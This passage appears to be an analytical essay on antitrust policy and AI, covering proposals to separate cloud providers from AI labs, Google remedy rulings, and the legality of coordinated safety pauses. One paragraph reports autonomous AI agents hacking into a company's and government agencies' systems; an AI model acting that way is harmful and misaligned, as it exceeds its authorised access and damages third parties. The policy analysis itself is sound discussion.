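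Venture capital funds, stock market investors and paying customers could supply some of the funding labs need. An independent cloud company might also let labs pay later, because it would need to keep its data centres busy. Telecommunications companies offer a precedent for building infrastructure without owning the companies that use it. In *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, Ramzanali recalls that they expanded their networks for the internet startups of the 1990s while remaining in a separate industry.

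But that boom ended in a crash. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a similar crash in AI could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Labs that had just lost their largest backers would be easier to absorb.

New investors would probably want better terms, too. A cloud company can accept a lower return on its shares than an ordinary investor can, because it gets part of its investment back when the lab spends the money on its computing services.

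A separation would remove some of the richest investors in frontier training, and the institute does not expect government to replace them. The public computing it favours is for users whom the market serves badly. In *The Corner Newsletter* (2026), it calls a proposal for the government to take equity stakes in AI corporations "fundamentally unworkable". The remaining private investors would therefore have to pay for most frontier training.

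### Barnett's defence of the partnerships

The law professor Jonathan Barnett sees little to fix in the deals between large platforms and AI developers. In *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026), he concludes that these deals most likely reflect an efficient division of labour, in which platforms supply capital and computing while labs supply research skill. He pays particular attention to Microsoft and OpenAI. The article replies to regulators who have investigated such deals, and only indirectly to advocates such as Lynn.

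His best evidence is that developers usually work with several platforms. OpenAI, for example, reportedly agreed in 2025 to use Google's chips despite its partnership with Microsoft. A lab that can switch platforms is harder to exploit, and a platform without exclusive rights cannot easily keep a good model from its rivals.

Barnett also finds that every layer of the industry has more than one supplier. His table for August 2025 names four leading cloud providers, eight independent developers of general models, and six platforms with their own models. He estimates that investors had put $98.7 billion into the independent developers, and takes this as a sign that the need for capital does not keep newcomers out. He adds that technology leaders often fall quickly, as Nokia and BlackBerry did after the iPhone appeared.

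These figures are weaker evidence than the contracts. Listing four cloud providers leaves out the fact that three of them hold about two-thirds of the market. Some of the $98.7 billion probably came from the platforms themselves, almost a fifth of it if Barnett's total includes the $19 billion that von Thun and Hanley counted. A deal can also be efficient for both parties while making another developer wait longer for chips.

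One of Barnett's historical examples partly supports the institute's case. He explains that the IBM personal computer let people combine parts from different suppliers, such as Microsoft's operating system and Intel's processor, which made it cheaper for new companies to enter. Separation is meant to produce that kind of market. However, the personal computer industry developed this way without a court order, and Barnett would say that AI can too.

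### What American judges have done

Even when enforcers have proved that a large technology company broke the law, recent judges have refused to order a sale.

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally monopolised search. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell Chrome and, at first, give up its investments in AI developers. According to Barnett, the department dropped the demand about AI investments in March 2025 and asked only for notice of future deals.

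Mehta ruled on remedies on September 2, 2025, and let Google keep Chrome. He wrote that the government had overreached, because Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restraints. He prohibited exclusive contracts for distributing Search, Chrome and the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. He allowed Google to keep paying for placement.

Generative AI made Mehta cautious about drastic remedies, because he thought AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than traditional search companies had been for decades. He also worried that Google might repeat with AI what it had done in search, so the ban on exclusive contracts covers Gemini. The ruling therefore counts against a break-up but in favour of using antitrust law to keep AI distribution open.

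Both sides appealed. Enforcers want the appeals court to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), while Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly finding. Both asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

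A second Google case does more damage to the institute's argument. Judge Leonie Brinkema had found that Google broke antitrust law in advertising technology, and the government wanted it to sell its advertising exchange, which was central to the violation in a way that Chrome had not been in the first case. On September 2, 2026, Brinkema ordered changes to the business but refused to order the sale, which she called "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. The European Commission, however, had said that only selling part of the business would fix the same conduct, as Constantin (2026) reports in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*.

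Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that American agencies have won none of their three attempts to break up large technology companies, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come. In the Meta case, the agency failed to prove a monopoly, so the judge never considered whether to order a sale. To separate Amazon, Microsoft or Google from its cloud business, a plaintiff would have to prove a monopoly and then persuade the judge to order a sale, and Barnett's evidence would help the defence on both points.

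The institute still favors breakups, and published its call to break up Waymo and Google Maps two months after Brinkema's decision. Von Thun and Hanley had already argued that sales are simpler than rules of conduct, which companies can evade and officials must keep supervising. They cite Microsoft, which the European Commission fined €561 million in 2013 for failing to show users a choice of browsers as it had promised. The search case is a newer example, since Google and the government were still arguing over how to carry out Mehta's ruling more than a year later, as Law360 reported in *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

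Von Thun and Hanley also admit that lawsuits are slow. The European Commission spent seven years investigating Google's shopping service, and the appeals lasted another seven. They prefer new legislation, or powers like those of Britain's competition authority, which can impose remedies on a whole market without proving that anyone broke the law. American agencies have no such power, and The American Prospect notes that bipartisan bills to separate digital businesses have not passed.

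### Whether past separations fit AI

American lawmakers have separated industries before. Lina Khan's *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019) describes examples in railroads, banking, television and telephones. The aims included removing conflicts of interest and preventing companies from using protected profits to enter new markets. Von Thun and Hanley also cite the break-up of Standard Oil.

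Standard Oil was a holding company, so in 1911 the Supreme Court could divide it largely along the boundaries of the companies it held. Selling a stake in an AI lab would be similar, and so would selling Waymo, which is already a separate subsidiary. Google's cloud business is not a separate subsidiary, so splitting it off would not follow an existing company boundary.

The AT&T breakup is a closer precedent for splitting up cloud companies, but a less encouraging one. The settlement separated local telephone service from long-distance service and barred the new local companies from several other businesses, including information services. Judge Harold Greene then spent years deciding requests for exceptions. He lifted the ban on information services in 1991, and Congress replaced the settlement's rules in 1996. The separation worked, but the restrictions had to be revised repeatedly, even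 though the telephone industry changed more slowly than AI does.

Railroads are Lynn's model for equal service. According to Tech Policy Press, they secretly gave Standard Oil and other large shippers rebates of up to 50 percent until regulation ended the practice. Regulation achieved this more by requiring equal terms than by separating businesses, although in 1906 Congress also barred railroads from carrying most goods they produced themselves.

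High Scalability's *The Cloud is Not a Railroad* rejects the comparison between cloud providers and railroads, and opposes a rule that would stop cloud providers from selling services on top of their basic platform. Coal is plainly different from the track that carries it, but a cloud company sells storage, databases that run on the storage, and tools for running AI models on both, so a law would have to specify where the platform ends.

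Separating a cloud computing business from the rest of a company would be difficult but possible, because outside customers already rent computing by the hour at a known price. No comparable boundary separates Gemini from the phone software around it, and Google can redesign both before a court finishes defining them.

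## Whether antitrust makes AI safer

Separating Gemini from Android would not change what Gemini can do. Antitrust law acts on market power, and a model that can help someone make a weapon stays dangerous whoever owns it. Some writers on AI safety also see competition as part of the danger, because a developer with more rivals may take less care and antitrust law may forbid developers from agreeing to slow down.

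### Dangerous models and who owns them

Barrett writes in *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (2026) that swarms of OpenAI's autonomous agents hacked into another company's systems in July 2026. OpenAI later disclosed hacks of two Australian government agencies, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). OpenAI is not one of the five companies that Lynn accuses of building a private state. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, so separating the two companies might have changed who paid for the agents, but probably not how they behaved.

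The Open Markets Institute argued in its 2023 report, *AI in the Public Interest*, that competition policy helps keep AI safe and accountable. This can be true for one of the harms it lists, the fragility of systems that depend on a few suppliers.

Imagine that every supplier of AI has a 2 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year, and that the failures are independent. With n suppliers, the chance of at least one failure is

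1 − (1 − 0.02)^n

If each supplier independently has a 2 percent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 2 percent with one supplier and about 18 percent with ten. Whether ten suppliers are safer depends on how far a failure spreads. If a fault cuts off only the supplier's own customers, a single supplier serving every hospital in the country has a 2 percent chance of cutting them all off. With ten equal suppliers, failures are more frequent, but each affects only a tenth of the hospitals. The average loss is the same, and a national collapse becomes almost impossible. However, if the failure is a model that shows a terrorist how to make a pathogen, one such model is enough to cause the harm, and ten developers are about nine times as likely as one to produce it. Real developers use similar methods and may share the same faults, which would reduce both the protection against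 a national collapse and the added risk from a dangerous model.

The separations the institute proposes would keep each lab intact, so they would not add developers in this way. Equal access to cloud computing is easier to defend on economic grounds but more open to this objection, since it is meant to help new developers enter. The objection applies even more strongly to the institute's support for open-source AI, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but not one that thousands of people have downloaded.

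### The race between developers

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that commercial pressure could push the leading labs into a race to the bottom on safety. A lab that spends three more months testing a model loses three months of sales and perhaps its lead, while much of the benefit goes to people who aren't its customers. Each lab may also think it is more careful than the others and conclude that it should stay ahead.

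Public appeals have done little to change this. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, asked all AI labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused.

Felstead cites a 2013 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which enmity between competing teams can raise the danger of an AI disaster. Adding teams can also raise it, which gives some support to critics of break-ups. But two developers can race as hard as ten, and the labs that worry Felstead are already racing even though Lynn considers their industry far too concentrated. A monopoly would remove the pressure from rivals, but it would also remove any chance for a rival to win customers with a safer product.

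Felstead wants labs to cooperate on safety while they keep competing, and he is not arguing against Lynn. Labs could test one another's models, report accidents and near misses, share computing power for safety research, or agree on common standards. He also lists an agreement to pause development when a model crosses a safety threshold, which is much harder to reconcile with antitrust law.

### When competitors agree to pause

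In 2026 the Anthropic Institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system would design and build its own successor without human help. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A lab that stopped alone would only let another developer take the lead.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks the labs' lawyers might have good reason to advise against a joint pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without hearing a justification. Agreements to restrict output are a standard example, and a joint pause looks like one because competitors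 would be promising not to develop or release products.

The antitrust risk of a coordinated pause depends on how it is designed. Felstead analyzes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work and notifies the others, which stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. If each lab decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal commitment to stop carries the most risk. Labs could also sign separate contracts with a single auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead finds that version easier to defend, although one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's product.

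A pause works only if it has firm commitments, notice to rivals, verification and some penalty for cheating. Those features would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead suggests that judges might treat AI more charitably because its catastrophic risks fall largely on people outside any transaction. That distinction is fairly weak, since a badly designed bridge also endangers people who never hired the engineer. A lab would also face years of litigation, damages of three times the proven loss, and possible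 suits from state attorneys general, who need not follow federal enforcement policy.

The problem largely disappears if the law requires the pause. Companies that obey a statute are not conspiring, so Congress could order developers to stop at defined capability thresholds without changing antitrust law. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. A supporter of Lynn can therefore consistently oppose private pause agreements and favour a compulsory pause.

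AI labs already cooperate in many other ways. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share some safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests.

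Still, companies have less official guidance than they used to. In guidelines from 2000, the FTC and the Justice Department recognised that competitors sometimes need to collaborate. The agencies withdrew those guidelines in 2024, while Lynn's ally Lina Khan chaired the FTC. On February 23, 2026, they asked for comments on a possible replacement, as a submission from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University notes. Felstead had warned in an earlier article for Lawfare that perceived legal risk alone can deter cautious companies. Neo-Brandeisians who say that existing law permits safety talks therefore have a particular reason to want clear guidance back.

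### The exemption dispute of 2026

Congress considered an antitrust exemption before the public argument began. In July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, backed a bill that would let AI labs share information about threats (Mills, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill at one stage of its negotiation (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). The July bill dealt with sharing information, such as a warning about a new kind of cyberattack, which is very different from agreeing to delay a product.

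Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a deliberate slowdown in a September 12 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and said that some safety talks between competitors would need an antitrust waiver. He warned that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. A company can slow down on its own without one, but a rival may then take the lead, which is the problem Anthropic had described.

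FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded within days. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He objected to companies asking for both regulation and an exemption, arguing that regulation could keep newcomers out and an exemption would then let the established companies coordinate behind that barrier. The administration later dismissed the companies' request in similar terms, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

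The consumer lawsuit *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on September 18, accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiff's side will have to prove an agreement, and executives who each publicly recommend a slowdown have not necessarily made one. Even so, the suit came less than three months after Felstead warned of private litigation, and it will make his warning harder for a lab's lawyers to dismiss.

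On September 29, AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, which President Trump called "morally" binding. His approval does not protect them from antitrust law as a statute could. If they turn the accord into firm promises to hold back products, they again risk violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act. An accord that commits them to little avoids that risk but may do little for safety.

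### The replies from Lynn's allies

Daniel Hanley, who writes for the Open Markets Institute's newsletter, and Arnav Rao answered the labs in Washington Monthly in October. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they accept that safety talks should take place and offer a way to structure them until "real leadership arrives in Washington". They are closer to Felstead than "ruse" suggests, because he also rejects a general exemption and wants strict conditions on any narrow one.

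They have good reason to be suspicious. During a joint pause, every participant could stop spending on its next model and keep selling the current one. The leader would keep its lead and customers would wait longer for something better, which is the result a cartel would want. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, raised a similar worry about an earlier coalition of AI companies formed for cyber defence. It recommended an existing procedure in which companies describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask for a "business review letter" giving the department's view of whether the plan is legal.

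A company can profit from a rule and still be right that the public needs it. Suspicion of Amodei's motives is not evidence about whether the internet is at risk. It is a better reason to have an outside auditor, rather than the labs, decide when the pause starts and ends, and to ban any discussion of prices or customers.

Antitrust specialists seem to share the opposition to an exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (November 17, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, polled experts from across the political spectrum on how the law should treat competitors that slow new capabilities for safety. Most resisted an exemption, and the most common answer was that the agencies should issue guidance instead. One respondent pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought the engineers' case might prevent agencies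 from trading off competition against safety at all. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination.

The Chamber chose the respondents, kept them anonymous and published no count, so the poll is better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of its exact balance. Guidance, the favoured solution, can reassure companies about the FTC and the Justice Department, but it does not stop private plaintiffs, such as the one in *Buist*, from suing. Only a statute could reliably protect companies from those suits.

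Zephyr Teachout, another ally of Lynn, made a broader argument in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She sees the industry's requests for an antitrust exemption, a special AI regulator and a federal ban on state AI laws as attempts to escape ordinary law. She traces this habit to Section 230, the American statute that has shielded internet companies from many lawsuits since the 1990s. She also argues that companies can share safety information without permission to collude, and that a cartel could protect itself from the pressure of liability.

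Teachout's alternative relies on lawsuits. State attorneys general, private plaintiffs and whistleblowers would share enforcement, so an industry could not disable it by capturing one federal agency. Liability made cars safer, and failure-to-warn suits forced drug companies to disclose risks that regulators had missed. She expects liability to work before an accident as well as after, because investors will not finance a product that could bring ruinous claims.

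The case for many enforcers is strong, but liability works less well for catastrophes than for cars. A company worth $500 billion might have a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage would be $100 billion, but the owners' expected loss would be at most $5 billion, because a court cannot collect more than the company has. Investors would have reason to fund a project that was terrible for everyone else. Barnett's figures showed that investors had already put large sums into independent AI developers, even though the heads of leading labs had been warning of catastrophe for years.

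Teachout wants Congress and the states to pass safety laws in addition to liability, and accepts that expert agencies can help if other enforcers back them up. Khan also dismissed the White House accord and told ABC News that Congress needed to legislate, as it had for railroads, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power. All three industries acquired specialised federal regulators, including the commission that enforced the railroad law Lynn most admires. An antimonopoly argument against AI companies writing their own rules is therefore a weak argument against a specialised AI regulator.

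### Where safety needs its own rules

Dispersing power reduces some serious dangers. It limits the damage when a dominant supplier fails, and it makes it easier for a government to switch off a reckless company's product if others can replace it. It may help most against the misuse of AI by its owners. Felstead cites a 2025 report by Tom Davidson and colleagues on how a small group could use AI to seize power. This would be harder if independent companies controlled comparable models, and a private agreement among the leading labs could increase the danger.

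The other dangers need rules about the models themselves. Before release, a developer has to find out whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. The developer also has to stop its agents from breaking into other people's computers, and it has to report failures. Someone outside the company needs the authority to stop a release. Antitrust enforcement can punish a merger or a boycott, but neither it nor market structure provides these safeguards.

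The Open Markets Institute supports AI safety rules mostly by defending states' power to make them. None of the eight immediate actions in its 2023 report would require a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities. But in 2025 the institute opposed a House proposal to override state AI regulation. *Open Markets Lambasts House Committee's Blank Check to Silicon Valley Oligarchs* called the proposal a "democracy-free decade" for corporate interests. In August 2026 the institute's Center for Media and Digital Governance urged the FTC to withdraw a proposed policy statement on AI accuracy because it believed the agency was trying to undermine state safeguards, according to the institute's *Testimony & Comment Letters*. These positions would leave states free to pass safety laws, but they don't specify which capabilities should trigger a pause or who should run the tests.

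State law might also offer a way around the exemption dispute. An article in ProMarket's *Artificial Intelligence* series argues that states can facilitate a slowdown without the federal government. The Supreme Court has long held that federal antitrust law does not reach private conduct that a state clearly authorises and actively supervises. Unless Congress had already barred states from regulating AI, California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, could in principle use that doctrine to set the terms of a pause and supervise it. The labs would then be protected from antitrust suits without controlling the pause.
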